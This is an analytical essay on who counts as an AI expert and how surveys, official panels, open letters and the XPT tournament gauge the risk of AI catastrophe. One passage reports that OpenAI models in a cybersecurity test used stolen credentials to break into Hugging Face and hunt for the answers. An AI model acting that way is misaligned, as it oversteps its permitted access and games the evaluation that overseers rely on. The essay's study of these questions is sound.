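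Murphy and colleagues counted people as having "ties to effective altruism" if they support the movement, have had funding from it, or focus their work on AI safety or global catastrophes, even with no connection to the movement. They made the definition broad on purpose, to get an upper limit. But it includes most people whose main job is to study the dangers of advanced AI. Giving this group less weight to correct for an over-represented movement therefore also gives less weight to the people who have studied those dangers most, while someone who considers them the real experts would want to give them more.

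The team also gave each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight, although policy experts make up 35% of the panel and economists 20%. The equal weights were a choice, since nobody knows what share of "the experts" on AI should be economists. They probably had little effect on LEAP's main results, because the four groups gave similar forecasts of AI's progress and use. The choice of group may matter more for estimates of catastrophe, since Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave quite different ones.

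### The European Union's panel

Governments have also had to decide who counts as an expert when appointing official advisers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel that advises regulators and can alert them to serious risks from general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task). The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for "a PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience", together with proven scientific impact on research into AI or its effects.

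Of the rules in use, this is the closest to a formal qualification, but it is much looser than a licence. Candidates needed expertise in only one of the relevant areas, so two members could qualify without having studied any of the same things. The areas include cybersecurity, loss of control, measuring computing power, and forecasting AI's capabilities and risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also sets conditions unrelated to knowledge. The panel has at most 60 members, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. When two candidates are equally qualified, the one from the under-represented gender gets the place. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could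 affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interests.

The European Commission announced the panel's members in June 2026. Of the 60 it lists, 49 come from the EU, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. Most work at universities, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The rules limit how many members can come from one country, but not from one institution. Five of the 60 are current or former members of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university.

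The national limits may exclude a fourth well-qualified German in favour of a weaker candidate from a country with few applicants. That can be sensible for a body that 27 governments need to trust, but it makes the panel a poor sample of expert opinion in general. The ban on company employees protects members' independence but leaves the panel with less first-hand knowledge of the newest systems.

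### The United Nations' panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists the selection criteria as "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Members need no degree or publication. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

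More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's FAQ about the panel, so about one in 65 was chosen. The 19 women and 21 men have 37 nationalities between them. China, Germany and the United States have two members each and the other countries have one, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading AI models. Unlike the EU, the UN doesn't bar employees of AI companies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa has long experience of how technology affects public debate, but she wouldn't have qualified as an expert under any of the rules based on AI papers or citations.

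The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's reported links to a state-owned bank. The United States mainly objected that the UN had exceeded its mandate, but it also complained of the "nontransparent way" the members were chosen, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The selection criteria are public, but they are so broad that they could justify choosing many different groups of 40 from the 2,600 candidates.

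The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel therefore can't assess whether armies would give AI systems control of weapons, which matters to any estimate of extinction risk.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations commented on drafts, as did senior advisers, civil-society organisations and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writers had the final say on the text.

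Some of the contributors disagree sharply with each other. The senior advisers include Stuart Russell, who has warned about extinction for years; Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the 2023 AI Impacts survey; and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to have modest economic effects. This range of views makes the report less likely to present only one faction's case, but outsiders can't measure how much influence each adviser had.

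The three official projects also share people. Bengio takes part in all of them. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, helped write, advised on or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, as did at least three of the UN panel's 40. If the three projects agree about a risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who follow one another.

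### How the official reports describe disagreement

None of these projects set out to poll its members. The Safety Report describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be.

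The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a further group of experts who "consider it likely to occur". The 2026 summary doesn't mention them separately. They may have changed their minds, or the writers may have shortened the sentence. Readers can't tell which, because "some" could mean 5% of experts or half of them. The IPCC avoids part of this problem by giving its terms numerical meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. It can do this because its authors can agree on a range, which AI experts are far from doing.

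*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) later quotes a version of the sentence from the Safety Report as evidence that experts have reached no consensus on loss of control, so the two documents do not provide independent assessments on this point.

Bengio and colleagues say more about why experts disagree. They trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. On jobs, they report that some economists expect little effect on overall employment while others expect large falls in both wages and employment, partly because the two sides make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Readers can check the evidence for each assumption, which they couldn't do with a bare count of opinions.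 In their first, interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), they also warned against relying on such counts, writing that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research".

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) includes a disclaimer that describes its contents as "a broad consensus" among the panel's members but adds that none of them has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't attribute a particular claim to a particular member. One passage warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A member who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could accept that wording as easily as one who put it at 50%. When the General Assembly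 appointed the panel, the British representative urged its members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

Definitions vary between the official projects too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test used stolen or compromised passwords and keys to break into the systems of Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers. The UN panel discussed this in a report to the General Assembly in September. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify under that definition, but not under the Safety Report's, because people did stop it. The difference between the Safety Report's statement in February that current systems could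 not cause a loss of control and the UN panel's warning in September may therefore reflect the change of definition as well as the new evidence.

### What a signature shows

The experts who sign open letters choose themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Safety Report's interim edition, several hundred AI researchers signed it.

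The letter is good evidence that some people in the field are also concerned about extinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Bengio and others, cites the letter and the 2023 AI Impacts survey to show that many AI researchers think a loss of control could be as severe as human extinction, and adds that opinions on the probability vary. The survey supports the claim about loss of control better than the letter does, because one of its questions was about losing control. The letter leaves out how extinction might happen, as the interim edition points out, so a person who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it.

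A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who put the chance at 1% might sign because the loss would be so great, while someone who put it at 10% might refuse because they expected governments to respond badly.

A letter also cannot show what share of experts agree with it, because nobody knows how many researchers saw it and decided against signing. Readers of a survey at least know how many people were invited. If 400 researchers signed a letter, they would be about 2% of the roughly 20,000 people whom AI Impacts tried to reach that year, but that would not mean the other 98% disagreed, since many of them may never have had the chance to sign. People who think the danger is negligible also have less reason to organise a letter.

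Signatures have one advantage over survey answers because they are public. A researcher who signs must be ready to defend the statement to colleagues and employers, so signing probably takes more thought than entering a number in an anonymous survey. A signature is especially informative when it goes against the signatory's interests, but it is hard to tell what those interests are for company heads, or for AI researchers in general.

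The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went much further. Organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the number of signatories later passed 100,000. Most of them can't be AI experts by any of the rules above, so the total measures public support for a ban. The researchers' signatures are still evidence of what experts think, but about policy as much as about risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign this time, which doesn't show that they changed their minds about the danger, because a person can think AI might cause extinction and still oppose a ban.

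The 2025 statement also makes the ban depend on an expert consensus but does not specify who the experts would be. Separate panels of machine-learning authors, safety researchers and members from every country might reach that consensus at very different times, or only one of them might reach it. None of the rules in the table tests whether a person's long-term judgement is good.

| Rule | Who gets in | Who is left out |
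|---|---|---|
| A recent paper at a leading venue (AI Impacts) | Anyone who publishes AI research, including students | Company staff who don't publish; people who study AI's effects in other fields |
| Number of citations (Müller and Bostrom; part of LEAP) | Established researchers in large fields | Younger people; people in small fields or outside universities |
| Job at an AI company or policy institute (part of LEAP) | People who see new systems early or study policy full-time | Independent researchers; critics whom such employers wouldn't hire |
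| TIME's list (part of LEAP) | People with influence or fame, whatever their knowledge | Able people whom journalists haven't noticed |
| Referral by peers (part of LEAP) | Colleagues of people already chosen | People without contacts on the panel |
| EU scientific panel | Holders of a PhD or equivalent experience, mostly European academics | Employees of AI providers; most non-Europeans |
| UN panel | Specialists from many countries and disciplines | UN staff; a third applicant from any country or employer |
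| International AI Safety Report | Writers and advisers, and people whom governments nominate | People unknown to the organisers and to governments |
| Open letter | Anyone who agrees and is willing to say so publicly | People who disagree, never saw it or dislike its wording |

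## Do AI-risk specialists judge the risk differently from other researchers?

AI-risk specialists, whose main work is studying or reducing large-scale harm from advanced AI, tend to give higher estimates of the danger than other researchers. They have an obvious claim to be the experts, because most machine-learning researchers have never studied the question closely. Only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given it "a great deal" of thought. If specialists give higher estimates because they know more, their estimates deserve extra weight. But if people who already fear AI are the ones who become specialists, the higher estimates mostly reflect who joined the field.

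### What the two groups have answered

The difference dates back at least to Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among those in ordinary technical research.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports the 44 replies. The median estimate was about 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and about 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do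 what the people deploying them intended. This outcome includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and lose most of what they might have achieved. The 15 specialists in existential risk who joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) a year later gave a much lower median of 4.75%, but they were estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100.

Bensinger advised caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and because the averages leave out many caveats that respondents added. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, suggested that knowing who was asking might also have influenced respondents.

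Specialists disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included deliberate misuse of AI and a war brought about by developments in AI. The medians for the five scenarios were roughly equal because respondents disagreed with one another, though most thought some scenarios clearly more likely than others.

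Similar estimates of AI risk are harder to interpret when specialists disagree about where the risk comes from. Suppose one specialist gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, almost all of it from misuse, and another gives 20%, almost all of it from loss of control. Each thinks the other's main scenario is very unlikely. If both are right about that, the total risk is small, but if each is right about their own scenario, it is close to 40%.

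Other researchers have mostly given lower figures, though rarely in answer to the same question. Grace and colleagues list three such surveys:

| Respondents | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 | Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is "extremely bad" | Median of 2% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 327 of 6,323 | Could decisions made by AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed |
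| Computer science professors, 2023 | 216 | How they feel about where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |

Respondents to the 2019 survey, run by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gave median probabilities of 20% for extremely good outcomes, 27% for good, 16% for neutral and 10% for bad. They had published at the same two conferences as the respondents to the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, whose median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The 2019 median for "extremely bad" was lower, but AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, which may explain the difference.

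The survey of computational linguists, who study how computers process language, had a response rate of only 5%. It also did not measure probability, so respondents might have disagreed about whether a 1% chance counts as plausible. The survey's statement mentioned only decisions made by AI, so someone who feared deliberate misuse could have disagreed with it.

A larger and newer survey also found AI researchers divided. University College London polled 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

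### Field's survey

Bensinger's median of about 30% is 15 times Zhang's 2%, but the two surveys asked such different questions that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from differences of opinion. Field showed the same statements to safety researchers and to other people in machine learning, which allows a fairer comparison.

Severin Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship at ERA, a research programme in Cambridge. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship. Of the 111 who replied, 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. The published percentages for occupation fit 86 people: 57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' average scores in the table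 below are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

Field used the language model Claude to find the most common objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and reworded them as statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
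| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

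The safety researchers were far less willing to call the risks overstated or to rely on an off switch, and they expected AGI sooner. But all three groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The groups seem to disagree more about whether people could stop such systems than about what goals they would have.

The largest gaps are too wide to be due to chance, even with only seven people. But most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so they may not resemble specialists elsewhere.

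Field also tested how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table lists six of them, with the share of respondents who had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
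| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are becoming more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
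| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random field | A statistical model of how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

Of the respondents, 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The paper's abstract counts only the first group as having heard of it.

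People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Nearly everyone who trains AI models practises empirical risk minimisation, yet 43% of respondents hardly knew the name. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the main claim of instrumental convergence, though most of the sample did not know that term. The survey clearly shows that many machine-learning researchers have not read the safety literature, but it is weaker evidence that they have never considered the arguments.

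### Two clusters of opinion

Field found that answers tended to group into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. When Field asked respondents for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another named the idea that people can turn AIs off.

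The second group knew the safety terms better, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. Field relates this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who tend to reason from the failures of existing systems, and people with a more philosophical approach, who reason about the limits of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about things no current system could do. On this view, specialists and engineers may disagree partly because they trust different kinds of evidence.

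Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people. The seven safety researchers probably account for much of the gap, since their average score of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed with the statement. If all seven knew the term, removing them would leave four out of 19, or 21%, and a difference between 21% and 41% in groups of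 this size could be chance. Similarly, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others, which could also be chance.

Some respondents also explained their scepticism. After reading a text about AI risk, one objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it told a dramatic story without evidence. Reading more about scalable oversight would not answer either objection.

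### Two tables that conflict

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is better evidence on whether people who think more about the subject worry more, because it had 25 times as many respondents, all of them published AI researchers. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about it.

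As with the survey's other extinction medians, the gap probably exaggerates the difference, because so few answers lie between 5% and 10%.

Grace and colleagues also compared the two groups' answers to the question about five long-run outcomes of HLMI. One table in their paper gives the share of each group that gave an outcome a probability above 10%, and another gives each group's median. Most of the figures in one table are incompatible with those in the other.

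| Group | Outcome | Share giving more than 10% | Median | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought more | Extremely bad | 71% | 5% | No |
| Had thought more | Extremely good | 41% | 15% | No |
| Had thought less | Extremely bad | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Had thought less | Extremely good | 68% | 10% | No |

At least half of a group's answers must be at or below its median. If the median is 5%, no more than half the group can have given more than 10%, so the 71% figure is impossible. The same reasoning rules out the 68% figure. The 41% figure is too low, because at least half of a group with a median of 15% must have answered 15% or more.

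The mistake is in the table of shares, because its figures don't fit the survey's overall result. The table covers 1,113 people who had thought a lot and 621 who had thought little. If its figures were right, about 790 people in the first group and 211 in the second put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, or about 1,000 in total. But only about 1,020 of the 2,704 people in the whole survey put the chance at 10% or more. That leaves about 20 of the roughly 970 people who had thought a moderate amount. The share would then be 34% among people who had thought little, 2% among those in the middle and 71% among those who had thought a lot, which would be very strange.

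Most likely, someone swapped the 41% and the 71%, and wrote "greater than 10%" instead of "at least 10%" in the table. With both corrections, all four shares fit the medians. The share giving at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes would then rise from 34% among people who had thought little to about 37% among those in the middle and 41% among those who had thought a lot, which is a much more natural pattern. The published figures are the same in the January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers, which would show whether this explanation is right.

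If the figures were swapped, researchers who had thought more about the subject were only slightly more worried than those who had thought less. They were also slightly more hopeful, since 71% of them would have given extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 10%, compared with 68% of those who had thought less, and their median was higher too. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues cite the table of shares to argue that examples of small probabilities would not radically lower researchers' estimates. A gap between 34% and 41% supports that argument much less than a gap between 34% and 71%.

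### Whether study causes worry or worry causes study

Even a firm link between how much people have thought about AI risk and how much they worry about it would not show which causes the other. Studying the subject may reveal dangers that other people miss, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and do not choose between them.

Career choice alone could produce a large difference between specialists and other researchers, even if nobody learned anything or changed their mind. If 100 of 1,000 researchers were very worried about AI, and 20% of the worried and 1% of the others became specialists, then 20 of the 29 specialists (69%) would be very worried, compared with 10% of all researchers.

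Specialists who come to think the danger is small also have little reason to stay in the field, and later surveys of specialists will miss those who leave. Those who remain work mostly with colleagues who share their concern, and their jobs may depend on funders who share it too. Machine-learning researchers are selected in the opposite direction, since someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may not want to help build it.

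The best evidence would come from following the same people over time or from getting them to study AI risk for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

| Evidence | If study causes worry | If worry causes study |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' estimates when they enter the field and five years later, including those who have left | Ordinary at first, then rising | High from the start, then steady |
| Researchers chosen at random and paid to study the arguments for several months | More worried than those not chosen | No more worried than those not chosen |
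| Civil servants whose employer moves them to AI risk | As worried as people who volunteered | Less worried than people who volunteered |

Both explanations could be partly true, in which case specialists would start out more worried than average and become more so.

Field's survey included a small experiment of the second kind. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading a short text chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes very rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

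This counts a little against the idea that exposure to the arguments is enough to cause worry. But only about 22 of the 87 remaining participants read each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. The reading also took less than five minutes, while a specialist may have spent years on the subject. An argument that takes months to understand would have had no effect here.

A longer experiment would also need balanced reading. People who think the danger is serious wrote much of the literature on AI risk, so a researcher who spent six months with it might become more worried either because the arguments are sound or because the replies to them were missing. To tell which, the organisers could give one group the best case for concern, a second group the best case against it and a third group both. If the third group ended up about as worried as the first, people with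 no prior reason to favour the case for concern would have found it persuasive even after reading the strongest objections.

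## How do superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe compare with experts'?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the closest thing so far to a test of how extended debate affects people's views of AI risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts on possible threats to humanity estimate the likelihood of various disasters and debate each other. It offered money for persuasive arguments. Hardly anyone had changed their mind by the end, when the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%.

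### Who took part and what they did

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, reverses these two numbers, which other accounts give correctly. The reversal must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table contains AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Most of the experts worked in universities, research labs or think tanks, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Two analysts sorted applicants into fields by their publications and work history, and a third person settled any disagreement. About 30 of the experts were experts on AI, around ten on nuclear war and 15 on existential risk in general. Most of the others knew about biological threats.

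Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the last stage every team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at each stage and had to explain them. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that the explanations ran to more than five million words.

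All participants estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and "catastrophe" as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Both are narrower than the extinction-level outcome in the AI Impacts surveys, which includes a permanent loss of human power. AI systems ruling over eight billion living people would count in the AI Impacts surveys but not in the XPT.

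### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers could plan to score forecasts for 2030 or earlier against actual events. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on the method, recommends it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for subjects where those scores are unavailable.

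Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. She enters that number, then guesses that the median superforecaster will say 2% and the median expert 6%. Emil guesses 0.5% and 4%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Emil scores better, whatever his own estimate of the risk. The rationale is that someone who understands the evidence and arguments well will also know how other well-informed people respond to them. Participants who both predicted the medians well and wrote persuasive explanations received bonus payments.

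Hadshar cites evidence that people who score well on this measure tend to forecast short-range events more accurately. Nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100. The reward was also indirect, since Dana's score depended on her guesses about other people's forecasts and not on her own forecast of 10%.

High scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters, a group of 16, gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, which is below the figure for superforecasters as a whole.

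These results have more ordinary explanations than that the best judges are the least worried. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, while the two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts together. People may also assume that others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the XPT report, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. If everyone guessed that others shared their view, those closest to the median forecasts would score best even if the medians were badly wrong.

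### Where the gap was widest

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
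| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |

The figures are medians, and the expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts on each risk. The AI extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. The 15 experts on existential risk in general gave a higher median than the AI experts, at 4.75%.

The difference between superforecasters and experts is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calculated the width of the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for most experts and five times for the general specialists. The superforecasters' interval contains 1%, so it can't go much above 2%, and the experts' contains 6%, so it can't go much below 2%. The two could therefore hardly overlap.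 As in the AI Impacts surveys, though, a narrow interval doesn't mean that a group's members agree.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms nuclear experts differed from superforecasters about as much as AI experts did. This suggests that some of the AI gap has little to do with AI. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, perhaps because some people think the world is more fragile than others do.

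Another possibility is that experts exaggerate all small probabilities. Karger thinks the near-identical answers on asteroids and other natural causes count against this, and they do show that experts will give estimates as low as 0.004%. But experts can consult records of asteroid impacts. They might take a small number from those records and still give far too large a number where no records exist.

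The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, and that of a biological catastrophe at 1.8%. But they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, and about 30 times as likely as disease. The institute asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information. Clancy calls the tournament the best available source on future biological catastrophes, but notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially about those too.

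The relative gap on AI was much larger for nearer dates:

| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Despite this, the two groups had similar priorities. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. However, in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet. They seem to have thought that nuclear war deserved more money overall, but that AI was more neglected.

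### The arguments on each side

Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasoning, and Hadshar collected the main points about AI.

| Point in dispute | Reasons for a higher estimate | Reasons for a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become advanced enough in time? | Recent progress has been faster than people predicted; making models bigger may keep working | It may take new breakthroughs; past forecasts of advanced AI were poor |
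| Could it kill nearly everyone? | It could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or inventions of its own, and need succeed only once | The logistics would be extremely hard; millions of people live in remote places; people would defend themselves |
| Would it have a reason to? | It might act first so that nobody could switch it off, or use up resources that people need | It would bear no ill will, and could look for resources in space |
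| Will developers get its goals right? | Safety research is slower than AI development, and there may be few chances to correct mistakes | Safety research is growing, and AI could help with it |
| Will people give it power? | Handing over important systems would be much more efficient | People will see the danger, and governments will regulate |

The point about remote places is a good reason to doubt predictions of extinction, since 5,000 survivors anywhere would be enough to avoid it, but not predictions of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. If it were the main source of disagreement, the two groups' estimates should have been much closer for catastrophe than for extinction. But the experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, compared with eight times for extinction.

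Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't explain much of the gap either. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and AI experts 20%. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and AI experts put it at 6%.

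The two groups disagreed mainly about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed. Multiplying each group's medians gives a rough overall risk of 0.13% (13% × 1%) for superforecasters and 1.2% (20% × 6%) for experts. The superforecasters' figure would rise to 0.2% if they adopted only the experts' view of when AGI would arrive, and to almost 0.8% if they adopted only the experts' view of its danger.

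### Why months of debate changed so little

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions. That didn't happen for most of the risks. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

This is surprising if each side respected the other. A superforecaster who started at 0.38% and gave the AI experts' 3% a one-third weight would have moved to about 1.3%. Most participants evidently treated the other group's opinion as almost no evidence.

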